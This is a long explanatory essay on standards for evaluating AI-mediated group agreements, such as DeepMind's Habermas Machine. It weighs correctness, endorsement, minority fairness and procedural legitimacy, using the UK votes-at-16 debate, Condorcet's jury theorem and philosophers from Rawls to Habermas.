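# Accuracy and legitimacy as standards for judging AI-assisted agreement

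## Four ways to judge an agreement on a question with no known answer

AI-assisted agreement is the use of artificial intelligence, usually large language models, to help a group of people reach a shared position. The software may summarise opinions, draft a text for the members to approve, or sort many comments by viewpoint. Researchers have tried it on immigration, the retirement age, prisons and climate policy. Someone can eventually check a group's answer to a sum or a diagnosis against the right one, but political questions have no known right answer, so anyone judging the AI's work needs some other test, or an argument that the usual test still applies.

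Five people in an imaginary UK group disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, with three in favour and two against. Each writes a paragraph in private, and an AI system turns the five paragraphs into one statement: the group supports votes at 16, provided schools teach more about politics, because people who get their first vote at 16 go on to vote more often in later life. Four of the five approve it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran similar sessions with groups of about five, and the voting age was among the questions. The voting age for the UK Parliament is 18, and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) describes a Bill that would make it 16 for all UK elections.

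Whether the session was a success depends on what one asks of it.

### The four standards

By the standard of correctness, an agreement is good if it matches the right answer. This requires a ground truth, an answer that can be established independently of what the group thinks. The group's conclusion may not have one, but its reason does, because an early first vote either makes people more likely to vote later or does not. For some years there seemed to be good evidence that it does from Austria, which lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. A 2019 study compared Austrians who could vote in 2008 at 16 with others who had just missed the cut-off and had to wait until 2013. *The Professor Will See You Now* (Cowley, 2025) reports that the study found later turnout about 28 per cent higher among those who could vote early. Other researchers then failed to reproduce the result, and an error in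 the original code turned out to have corrupted people's birth dates. With the correct dates, the effect disappeared. TU Dortmund's *Article in Electoral Studies published*, a summary of the re-analysis by Elisabeth Graf and colleagues, adds that new data on further elections did not provide sufficient evidence of an effect either. Cowley, a political scientist who is sceptical about votes at 16, complains that people still cite Austria to him. Five people who had read the uncorrected research could approve their statement in good faith without knowing that the evidence for it came from a coding error.

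Under the endorsement standard, an agreement is good if participants rate or rank it highly. Its advantage is that no outsider has to decide the right answer. Its weakness is that a high rating can mean several things. Tessler and colleagues allow that people may endorse a statement because they think it came out of a fair process, even where it departs from their own view. A high rating also doesn't show that the statement has much substance. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a system that pursues endorsement in very large groups might write short, bland texts.

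Minority fairness requires that a smaller group have influence on the agreement in proportion to its size. The two opponents should have roughly two fifths of the influence, though it takes some work to define what that means for a paragraph. This standard can conflict with endorsement. Suppose the system has two drafts, and the members would rate each from 1 to 7. The draft above gets 7 from each of the three supporters, and 5 and 1 from the opponents. A vaguer draft, about the importance of listening to young people, gets 5 from everybody. The first draft has the higher average, 5.4 against 5.0, but the vague one has the higher minimum, 5 against 1. A system that maximises the average picks the first draft and leaves one member with a text he rejects outright. A system that maximises the minimum picks the vague draft, which settles nothing. Researchers tried rules of both types in a predecessor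 of the system that Tessler and colleagues tested. Neither rule is proportional, because averaging can ignore a minority and maximising the minimum lets a single dissenter outweigh everyone else.

One can also drop the requirement of a single text. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI systems that represent people in deliberation, reviews tools that write one consensus statement, tools that map the disagreement, and methods that select a set of statements to represent opinions in proportion to their support. In a set of five, for example, three statements could go to the supporters and two to the opponents. This would be fair to the minority, but the result could hardly be called an agreement.

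The last standard, procedural legitimacy, concerns how the group reached its agreement and whether that gives the result any claim to bind people. The five do badly by this standard. Nobody elected them or drew their names by lot. Tessler and colleagues recruited only adults, so sessions like theirs would exclude the 16- and 17-year-olds whose vote is at stake. Parliament has a far better claim, but even its members dispute the procedure separately from the policy. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a list of amendments for the House of Lords, includes one from Lord Udny-Lister that would require a referendum on the change within two years. A peer could favour votes at 16 and still want the referendum. The amendment leaves the franchise for that referendum to later regulations, so ministers would first have to propose whether 16- and 17-year-olds could vote in it.

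An agreement can meet one standard and fail another in other ways too. A statement limited to well-established facts about young voters would be correct, but might please none of the five. Most people accept a show of hands as a procedure, but a three-to-two vote gives the opponents nothing. Or suppose one opponent believes that votes at 16 would swing 120 seats. The House of Lords Library did count 120 constituencies where 16- and 17-year-olds outnumbered the winning margin in 2024, but the researchers it cites expect far fewer seats to change hands, because not all young people vote and those who do don't all vote the same way. Giving his claim a proportional share of the text would be fair to him but would mislead readers.

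### Factual, value and mixed questions

Which standard makes sense depends partly on the question. Evidence can settle a factual question, such as whether 16- and 17-year-olds in Vienna voted at a higher rate than slightly older first-time voters. In *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?*, Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014) checked the electoral lists for the city's 2010 election and found that turnout was 64.2 per cent at ages 16 and 17, against 56.3 per cent among first-time voters aged 18 to 20.

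A value question is one whose answer depends on what people consider important, so the facts alone cannot settle it. For example, the House of Lords Library reports Unicef's argument that people with the longest life expectancy should have a say in decisions with long-term consequences. Two people could agree on every life table and forecast and still disagree about this argument.

The voting age is a mixed question, meaning a value question that rests on checkable facts. Even the arguments from principle depend on facts. During the 2024 election campaign, Keir Starmer argued that people who can work, pay tax and serve in the armed forces should be able to vote. According to the Library's briefing, under-18s need parental consent to enlist, and Parliament has raised the minimum age for other things, such as buying tobacco, to 18. A person may therefore reject Starmer's conclusion on factual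 grounds while accepting his principle, or because they think the principle is irrelevant even if all his facts are right.

Most public questions combine matters of fact with matters of perspective. How many people a country should imprison depends in part on how prison affects reoffending, and the right retirement age depends in part on how long people live and what pensions cost. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and problems such as climate policy or migration, where legitimate perspectives diverge and no objectively correct answer exists. That distinction seems right for the final verdict on such a problem but is less helpful for its factual parts. A citizens' assembly on climate can be wrong about emissions, and an evaluation that treated the whole topic as a matter of perspective would miss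 the mistake.

A question that has no true answer is also easy to confuse with one whose answer nobody has found. Whether a first vote at 16 has a lasting effect is a question of the second kind. *Longer-Term Effects of Voting at Age 16* (Eichhorn and Huebner, 2025) contrasts with the null result from Austria. In its survey of 863 young people in Scotland, those who could first vote at 16 or 17 reported higher turnout in the 2021 Scottish election than those who had to wait until 18 or later, and the difference held up to seven years after the change. Scotland may differ from Austria, or an online survey in which people report their own voting may be less reliable than the comparison of Austrians born just either side of a cut-off. Either way, the question has a true answer that better data could settle, but no data could settle how large a gain in turnout would justify giving the vote to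 people whom others consider too young. Some philosophers think that questions like this also have true answers, which are very hard to find. If they are right, correctness applies to many more questions than it seems to.

When a group makes its decision, a question whose correct answer is unknown feels the same as one that has no correct answer, because nobody can check the group's answer in either case. But if a correct answer exists, all five members can agree and still be wrong, and later evidence may show it. If none exists, a critic can't call the agreement inaccurate and has to object to something else, such as who was missing from the discussion.

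### Legitimacy as a moral claim and as a belief

Legitimacy has a moral sense and a descriptive one. In the moral sense, a decision is legitimate if those who impose it are justified in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and in which a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe it is. Perceived legitimacy, people's reported belief that a procedure was fair, belongs with Weber's sense.

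Only the belief that a process was fair is easy to measure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a proposal for designing and evaluating systems of this kind, would assess legitimacy with procedural-justice scales, which are questionnaires about how fair a process seemed. Among the five, such a questionnaire could miss a miscounted vote. Some AI systems choose a draft by predicting how each member would rank the candidates, and Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Suppose the system misreads one of the opponents and counts his simulated vote for a draft he would have put last. Because nobody sees the error, all five report that the process was fair.

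In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, raises the related worry that people who take AI-written text to be neutral may examine it less closely. Some people make the opposite error and distrust a result simply because an algorithm produced it, even when the algorithm treated them well.

A decision can also be morally legitimate without being right. On John Rawls's account, as described in the encyclopedia, institutions can be legitimate but unjust. A voter who thinks it was a mistake to give 16-year-olds the vote can still accept that Parliament was entitled to do so. Philosophers disagree about where such an entitlement comes from, particularly about whether a good procedure is enough without good results.

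### Mediation and debate

An AI mediator is a system that takes in participants' views and proposes something they can agree on, or guides them towards it. In the Habermas Machine, the design that Tessler and colleagues tested, each participant first writes an opinion in private. One language model writes a batch of candidate statements, 32 for instance. A second model predicts, from each participant's opinion, how that participant would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner, as in a ranked-choice election. The participants read the winning statement and criticise it in writing, and the system repeats these steps with the criticisms added.

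AI debate is a method in which two AI systems defend different answers to the same question before a judge. They take turns making their own case and attacking the other's, and the judge then picks the better-supported answer. In training, the winner gets the reward. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check directly. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can recognise it once an opponent has pointed out the flaw in the other answer.

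On the Austrian finding, a debater has a strong reason to look for the mangled birth dates, because exposing them wins the argument, and the judge can check them. A mediator has no such incentive. If all five members believe the finding, a draft that repeats it will please them and a draft that corrects it may lose votes. The Habermas Machine could not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead it to produce an ill-informed statement.

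Mediation, however, has the advantage over debate on whether 16-year-olds should have the vote. The debaters may find no decisive flaw, and the verdict then reflects the judge's own values or the skill of the better advocate. Debate is also a poor way to find a compromise, since neither side gains anything by conceding a point. A mediator looks for concessions from the start, and might persuade an opponent by proposing votes at 16 together with more teaching about politics.

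The methods could work together. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues raise the possibility of using debate to supervise a mediator that has processed a thousand opinions, more than any person could comfortably read and compare. Even when the topic of the mediator's statement is not factual, it is a factual question whether the mediator based that statement on opinions that nobody expressed.

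### How the standard shapes the system

In machine learning, a poor choice of standard can affect how a system is trained as well as how its finished statements are graded. Tessler and colleagues trained their ranking model on participants' rankings and their drafting model on statements that participants had rated as high in quality, so the system learned to produce statements that participants approved of. Accuracy was not scored separately, so it could affect the training only where participants noticed an error and marked the statement down. The standard can also shape results without any training, as when a council chooses between rival mediators by satisfaction survey and gets the one that satisfies participants most.

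Researchers in the rest of the field are also drawn to correctness as a standard. According to Flechtner, most recent progress in the reasoning of language models has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model earns a reward for answers that pass an outside check. That suits mathematics and code. Where no check exists, evaluators tend to judge a discussion instead by whether speakers give reasons, show respect and respond to one another. Flechtner objects that a discussion can score well on all of this even if the speakers fail to take in each other's reasons. Sætra argues in Communications of the ACM that measuring success by agreement and endorsement leaves out whether the participants come to trust or respect one another, which a system that keeps them apart has no opportunity to encourage.

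*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes combining several measures: ratings and pairwise comparisons for endorsement; outside raters for clarity, informativeness and fairness; a measure of how well minority views survive from round to round; and the fairness questionnaires for legitimacy. It also recommends human raters over language models for judging whether a text represents people fairly. A statement containing the Austrian error could still do well on all of these measures.

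## Arguments for judging agreements by correctness

Suppose a village depends on migrant fruit pickers. With the help of an AI mediator, its fifty households agree unanimously that farmers may keep the pickers' passports until the harvest is in. Every household speaks, reads the drafts and votes. Everyone rates the statement 7 out of 7, so there is no dissenting minority to treat unfairly. Most people would still say that the village got the answer wrong, and that more votes in favour would not make it right.

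The plainest kind of case for the view that some answers to value questions are better than others, whatever a group thinks, is one where a group agrees on something wrong, and real examples are easy to find. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) mentions that the citizens of democratic Athens mostly accepted testimony from slaves only if it had been extracted under torture.

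On the opposing view, no such fact exists. Moral statements express attitudes, or are true only relative to a community's standards, so the village made no mistake. This view has some support, because reasonable people still disagree about values after they agree on the facts, and nobody knows of an observation that would settle those disagreements.

The two views lead to different ways of scoring an AI mediator. If some answers really are better, the row of 7s is at most evidence of a good agreement, and an evaluator can include test cases like the village, where the right answer is clear. A mediator that asked who was speaking for the pickers should then score higher than one that produced a unanimous text. If there is no fact about which answer is better, such test cases only measure whether the mediator shares the evaluator's attitudes. The evaluator must then rely on endorsement, fairness,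 procedure and the accuracy of any factual claims in the text.

Moral scepticism is also a problem for fairness as a standard, however. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, point out that a sweeping moral sceptic must also deny that there is any answer to whether a society ought to be democratic or avoid wars of conquest. By the same reasoning, it would not be a fact that minorities deserve influence in proportion to their size. An evaluator who rejects correctness because they think there are no moral facts, but then marks a mediator down for ignoring a minority, is still relying on a moral claim.

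The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a society can construct its own standard of correctness, as long as it does so before the group in question decides. The standard need not be a moral truth that exists apart from human beings. The village could then be wrong by the standards of the country around it. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) describes a more idealised version, in which the right answer is whatever ideal democratic agents would agree on. An actual group can miss that answer, especially if it leaves out the people whose passports are at stake. An evaluator can't look the answer up, but can ask whether better-informed and more impartial people would have signed the same text.

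### Epistemic democracy

Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to find good answers. The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the standard definition in a 1986 article responding to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that voting results are too unstable to reveal any popular will. The definition, which Schwartzberg quotes in full, has three elements.

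1. There is an independent standard of correct decisions, meaning an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on what people currently agree on or how a vote turns out.
2. Votes express beliefs about which policies are correct by that standard, as opposed to personal preferences.
3. People adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly because the beliefs of others are evidence about the correct answer.

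According to Schwartzberg, Cohen's own standard consisted of equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and John Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

The second element is hard for AI mediation to satisfy. When five people rank drafts about the voting age, one may rank them by how much he likes them, another by how much they would help her party, and a third by how good they would be for the country. Only the third ranking is a judgement about the right answer. The wording of the request therefore matters, because "Which statement do you prefer?" and "Which statement would be best for everyone it affects?" could produce the same rankings with different meanings.

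The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a stronger claim than Cohen's. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that democracy "maximizes our collective chances to make the right choices", other things being equal. Her reason is cognitive diversity, the variety of ways in which a group's members picture a problem, look for solutions and predict what will happen. She relies on mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that in some kinds of problem-solving a group's diversity matters more than its members' individual ability. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which all but one of the jurors start out ready to convict. After he raises doubts, the jurors compare what each has noticed and reach an acquittal that none of them would have reached alone.

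In Landemore's scheme, people find and improve the options through discussion, then predict which is best by majority vote. An earlier paper, *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Landemore, 2009), describes friends lost in a forest who disagree about whether to walk north or north-west. Landemore thinks the minority's main reason to go along with the majority is that the majority is more likely to be right about the way out.

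An AI mediator could help with the first stage. Fifty people who write down their views separately may mention things that would never come up in a meeting where three people do most of the talking. But if the mediator condenses the fifty texts into one smooth statement, and people read only that before they vote, much of the diversity of views will already be lost.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

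The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for the wisdom of majorities in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of choosing correctly. The votes are independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (keeping to odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

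Take voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. With three of them, the chance that all are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With five voters the figure is 68 per cent. With 101, at least 51 must be right, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

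When each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right result, because two added voters are more likely to correct a wrong result than to overturn a right one. They can change the result only if a single vote separates the two sides. The other votes then cancel out and one voter decides. The probability that this voter is wrong and both new voters are right is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.144. The probability that this voter is right and both new voters are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096.

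If voters are right only 40 per cent of the time, each extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Landemore accepts that if citizens share a prejudice or a systematic bias, majority rule amplifies it and may do worse than a single citizen picked at random. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent.

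### One AI adviser for a whole group

Now suppose that all 101 voters consult the same AI system, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and vote as it advises. They are then either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter who follows the AI.

A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because the votes still have a common cause even when voters don't copy each other. The encyclopedia's entry lists other common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy or overheated room. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that people in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally judge from one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a bigger jury will be misled too. The coding error in the Austrian turnout study misled everyone who read the study in the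 same way.

People rarely follow an adviser completely, but even partial reliance can make a majority much less accurate. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses a model in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Suppose the AI is the leader, there are 101 voters, and the AI and the voters' own judgements are each right 60 per cent of the time. If nobody follows the AI, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. This falls to a little over 91 per cent if each voter has a one in ten chance of following the AI, and to about 74 per cent if the chance is one in five. At one in two, it is 60 per cent, the same as if everybody followed the AI.

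The collapse comes early because, when the AI is wrong, the voters who copy it lower the group's average accuracy. If a fifth of the voters copy its mistake and the other four fifths are right 60 per cent of the time, the average voter is right only 48 per cent of the time. That is below one half, so adding voters now makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If fewer than one voter in six copies the AI, a large enough group can still outvote its errors. This fits a result that Schwartzberg credits to the philosopher David Estlund, that some deference to opinion leaders is compatible with the independence the theorem needs.

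A more accurate AI changes the comparison, particularly for small groups. If five people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If all five follow an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises to 90 per cent. For a group of 101 such people, following the AI would lower the majority's accuracy from 98 per cent to 90.

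Following the AI changes how strongly a consensus supports an answer, even when it makes the answer more accurate. When five independent people with 60 per cent accuracy all agree, they are right about 88 per cent of the time, because all five being right is far more likely than all five being wrong. When they agree because they all believed the same AI with 60 per cent accuracy, they are right 60 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the five votes cannot tell the two situations apart.

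*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a similar problem with panels of several AI advisers. In its mathematical model, advisers that make similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers. By contrast, if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61 per cent of cases. A narrow split gives people a reason to be careful that a single polished text does not.

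When a group uses a single mediator, agreement after mediation is weaker evidence of a good answer than the same agreement among people who had thought about the question separately. This is true even if the mediator recommends nothing, as long as everybody reads the same summary and it leaves out an objection. One precaution is to collect people's judgements before they see any AI text, as the Habermas Machine does with opinions, and to check later what changed and why. Using mediators from several developers may help less than hoped, since Sasahara and colleagues note that leading models share training data. If a thousand councils all used the same mediator, comparing them might not reveal its errors, because every council would have made them.

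### Objections to the theorem and replies

Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, considered the probability that a voter's opinion is correct to be a phrase "without definite meaning", as Landemore reports in her 2009 paper. If there is no fact about whether 16-year-olds should vote, then 60 per cent accuracy on that question means nothing. Landemore answers with political cognitivism, the position that it generally makes sense to call a voter right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judging by correctness requires only a standard that is independent of the group and its procedure, whether or not that standard is a moral truth in any deeper sense.

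The same entry suggests that in politics the problem is often a badly defined question. In a presidential election, for example, it may be unclear whether voters are supposed to judge who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy people's preferences. Of the five people discussing votes at 16, one could be answering a question about turnout, another about fairness to the young and a third about whether teenagers are mature enough. A mediator that first got them to agree on the question would be useful even to a sceptic. Some questions, such as what colour to paint the village hall, may be matters of taste, and the theorem doesn't apply to those.

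A different objection is that the theorem does not support democracy alone. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that supporters of rule by experts can use it too, with only experts voting. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 101 citizens.

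One reply, from Landemore's argument from diversity, is that experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, so eleven of them may be worth only two or three independent judges. Another is that people can't agree on who the experts are. A university degree, for instance, may be a poor guide to political judgement. Estlund adds that people without a vote could reasonably object to rule by experts whose superiority is open to doubt. These replies don't show that a crowd would estimate the cost of a pension scheme better than specialists, and it probably wouldn't. They are much stronger on who should bear that cost, since nobody is obviously qualified to answer that question.

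The hardest objection is that people's accuracy on moral questions is difficult to measure. A majority vote among 101 people is right 98 per cent of the time if each person is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. Researchers can check weather forecasts against the weather that follows, but to check moral judgements they would need an agreed set of answers, which would make the vote unnecessary.

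Doing well on clear cases, such as the passports, is weak evidence that people will do well on hard ones. Hard cases are hard because good considerations conflict, and clear cases do little to test skill at weighing them because the considerations all point the same way. The encyclopedia makes a related point about competence in general, that people may be right about most questions but usually wrong about a particular confusing type. So the theorem cannot establish that a moral consensus is correct. Its lesson about common causes still holds, and it can still be used for the factual claims in an agreement, whose accuracy can in principle be measured.

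Schwartzberg goes further. She would give up the independent standard altogether and keep only the idea that votes express judgements. In her "judgment democracy", institutions should respect citizens' judgements and help them judge well, without claiming that the majority has found the truth. An evaluator who took this view could still assess whether group members had judged carefully, without knowing the right answer.

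### Deferring to a morally competent AI

If some moral answers are better than others, and an AI system were better than people at finding them, a group might skip the mediation and adopt the AI's view. This would be a form of rule by experts, with the AI as the only expert. The group would need evidence that the AI is morally competent, and researchers disagree about what such evidence would look like.

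Haas and colleagues argued in a 2026 roadmap that good answers are not enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they separate performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from competence, which is having the understanding that would normally lie behind them. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their worry about a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so a group that defers to it may get a different morality depending on how the group phrases its question.

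A test can check for more than imitation by making models find the morally relevant features of a scenario themselves. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised most tests for giving models ready-made scenarios with those features clearly marked. When they wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at picking them out. The models tested were available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. A mediator needs to be able to pick out what is relevant because people mix their opinions with anecdotes and grievances.

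*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It revisits MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models had scored poorly when an AI judge checked their free-form answers against these lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models of the time captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included, while their free-form answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

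That is good evidence that models know which considerations people bring to moral problems, but weaker evidence of judgement. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6 per cent. A test on which these two models score about the same is probably measuring breadth of knowledge. Their scores differed by almost 18 points on the free-form answers, which require a model to select and organise considerations. Zhu and Lazar also treat making a list and building a reasoned answer as different tasks.

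Their study also shows that an expert answer key can be unreliable. They found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and when they rewrote the criteria to comply, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Anyone who measures moral competence by agreement with experts will count the experts' mistakes as the model's failures.

Some researchers therefore try to do without a human answer key. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing whether a model's judgements meet certain structural conditions before anyone decides which values it should have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses one such condition, transitivity. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience. A model that fails has no settled ranking for anyone to defer to.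 Passing doesn't show that the ranking is right, because a model that consistently ranked the farmers' convenience above the pickers' freedom would also pass.

Even if an AI had a proven record, there would still be a question about whether people should defer to it on moral matters. Philosophers have argued for years about moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Taking a doctor's word about a drug seems sensible, but taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, without seeing why, strikes many people as odd. Alison Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who defers may know that something is wrong, but can't explain why or work out what follows in a similar case. David Enoch defends deference, arguing that if you rely on your own judgement when a more reliable adviser is available, you expose other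 people to a greater risk that you will wrong them.

Enoch's argument is persuasive for the village. The pickers need their passports, and whether the farmers understand the reason matters much less. The argument is weaker for the five people discussing the voting age. If they adopt votes at 16 because an AI says they should, and someone then asks whether 16-year-olds should also be able to stand for Parliament, they have no reasons to extend to the new case and must go back to the AI. They also can't answer an opponent or notice when the AI has made a mistake. As a group, they are in the same position as the 101 voters with one adviser. They are still responsible for the agreement, since current AI systems can't take responsibility for it.

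Much of the loss disappears if the AI gives members a reason they can assess. Someone who reads that a picker without a passport can't leave an abusive employer may see the point at once and no longer need to trust the source. An evaluator could test for this by asking members a week later to explain their agreement and apply it to a new case without the AI, which those who had only deferred would struggle to do.

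### What remains if there is no moral truth

A person who doubts that there are any moral facts can still hold an agreement to some standards of correctness. The least controversial standard is that the agreement's factual premises should be true. An evaluator can check each factual claim in a group statement, then ask the members whether they would still sign without the claims that failed. For the five, the claim that an early first vote leads to a lasting habit would need at least a warning about the Austrian correction. If all four supporters would still sign, their approval did not depend on the mistake. If two would withdraw, the approval rested partly on an error, and the original rating overstated the policy's support.

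Consistency is another. At a minimum, a statement shouldn't contradict itself, and a mediator can produce contradictions even when every member is consistent. Suppose the five vote on two premises: that lowering the voting age to 16 would raise turnout in the long run, and that higher turnout would be a good enough reason for the change. They agree that the policy should go ahead only if both are true. One member accepts both premises, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. Each premise then has a majority of three to two, but four of the five reject the policy. A mediator that collected the most popular view on each point would write that turnout would rise, that this is reason enough, and that the group opposes the change. The group can recognize this error without a moral theory, but to fix it they must give up either a premise that most members believe or a conclusion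 that most of them want.

The strongest of these standards is a set of basic rights that no agreement may violate, however many people endorse it. Cohen's standard included equal basic liberties, and a sceptic can accept a similar list as a rule that a society has adopted in its constitution or in treaties. Such a list exists before the group meets, so it satisfies the encyclopedia's condition that the standard be independent of the group's decision. The village's agreement fails this standard, and an evaluator can give a mediator no credit for consensus on a text that violates these rights.

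A floor rules out only the worst agreements. It doesn't settle whether schools should teach more politics, for example. People also disagree about where the floor should be. Some supporters of votes at 16 think the vote is a basic right that 16-year-olds should already have, so for them the present voting age is below the floor. Their opponents think the right begins at 18, so an evaluator who wrote either age into the list would be deciding the question for the group.

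## Arguments for judging agreements by their procedure

Supporters and opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 may never agree on the right age, but they may agree on who should decide it and how. Defenders of procedural legitimacy think agreement on the procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept the decision, even if they still consider it wrong.

How far a procedure can justify its result depends partly on whether there is a right answer to find. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes three kinds of case, illustrated by a cake, a criminal trial and a series of bets.

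### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

Rawls illustrates what he calls perfect procedural justice with several people who want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. He cuts as evenly as he can, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest piece. Equal shares are the right result whatever the procedure, and this procedure is sure to produce them. Rawls thinks perfect procedural justice is rare in cases of practical interest.

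A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this, so a court may do everything properly and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, any result of a fair procedure is fair, because there is no separate standard for judging the result. For example, if friends bet willingly, at fair odds and without cheating, any final division of the money is fair.

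A fair bet justifies its outcome only if the bet takes place. A man who takes £50 from a friend's wallet can't defend himself by saying that he could have won it in a fair bet. This is a problem for AI systems that rely on votes nobody has cast, such as the predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) mentions proposals to simulate whole citizens' assemblies, which are meetings of a cross-section of the public, and to use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. If an assembly's conclusion has a claim on people because a fair meeting produced it, a simulation has no such claim, however accurate it is, and is only evidence of what a meeting would have concluded. Relying on predicted votes is less of a problem if the members then read the winning draft and can reject it, as in the Habermas Machine.

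Nobody has a procedure that is sure to give the right answer to a value question, so an AI-assisted agreement on one is not much like the cake. The agreement's factual premises are like the trial, because they are true or false and the group may get them wrong. Philosophers dispute whether value judgements have right answers. If they do, the agreement's value judgements are also more like the trial, and if they don't, they are more like the bets.

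Rawls's account of politics judges laws by both their content and the procedure that produced them. He thinks political procedures are at best imperfect, because principles of justice provide an independent standard and any workable constitution may produce unjust laws. But the standard is often too vague to pick out one law. Violations of basic liberties are usually obvious, whereas the most one can say of many economic and social policies is that they are not clearly unjust. For these he proposes "quasi-pure" procedural justice, in which a law is just if it lies within the range the principles allow and a legislature has enacted it in ways that a just constitution authorises.

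The village's decision to keep its fruit pickers' passports is outside any plausible range of acceptable answers, so a unanimous vote doesn't make it acceptable. One and two hours of politics lessons a week are probably both within the range, so a fair procedure can settle how much schools should teach. Even if voting ages of 16 and 18 are also both within the range, no constitution has authorised the five people discussing the voting age to choose between them.

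### Habermas on what everyone could accept

DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, though critics dispute whether it follows his ideas. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) holds that a norm, a rule about how people ought to act, is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a practical discourse. A practical discourse is a discussion in which people try to convince one another with reasons. He adds that all those concerned must be able to accept, without coercion, how the norm would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values if everyone followed it.

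The village fails this test. The rule about passports concerns the pickers, but nobody asked them, and it is hard to think of a reason that would persuade them.

Habermas distinguishes this kind of acceptance from a bargain. One opponent of votes at 16 might sign the group's statement because a supporter has promised to back him on another issue. Another might sign because she now thinks better teaching would address her worry about immature voters. Both might rate the statement 6 out of 7, but only the second has accepted it for the kind of reason Habermas requires. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would have to ask them why they signed.

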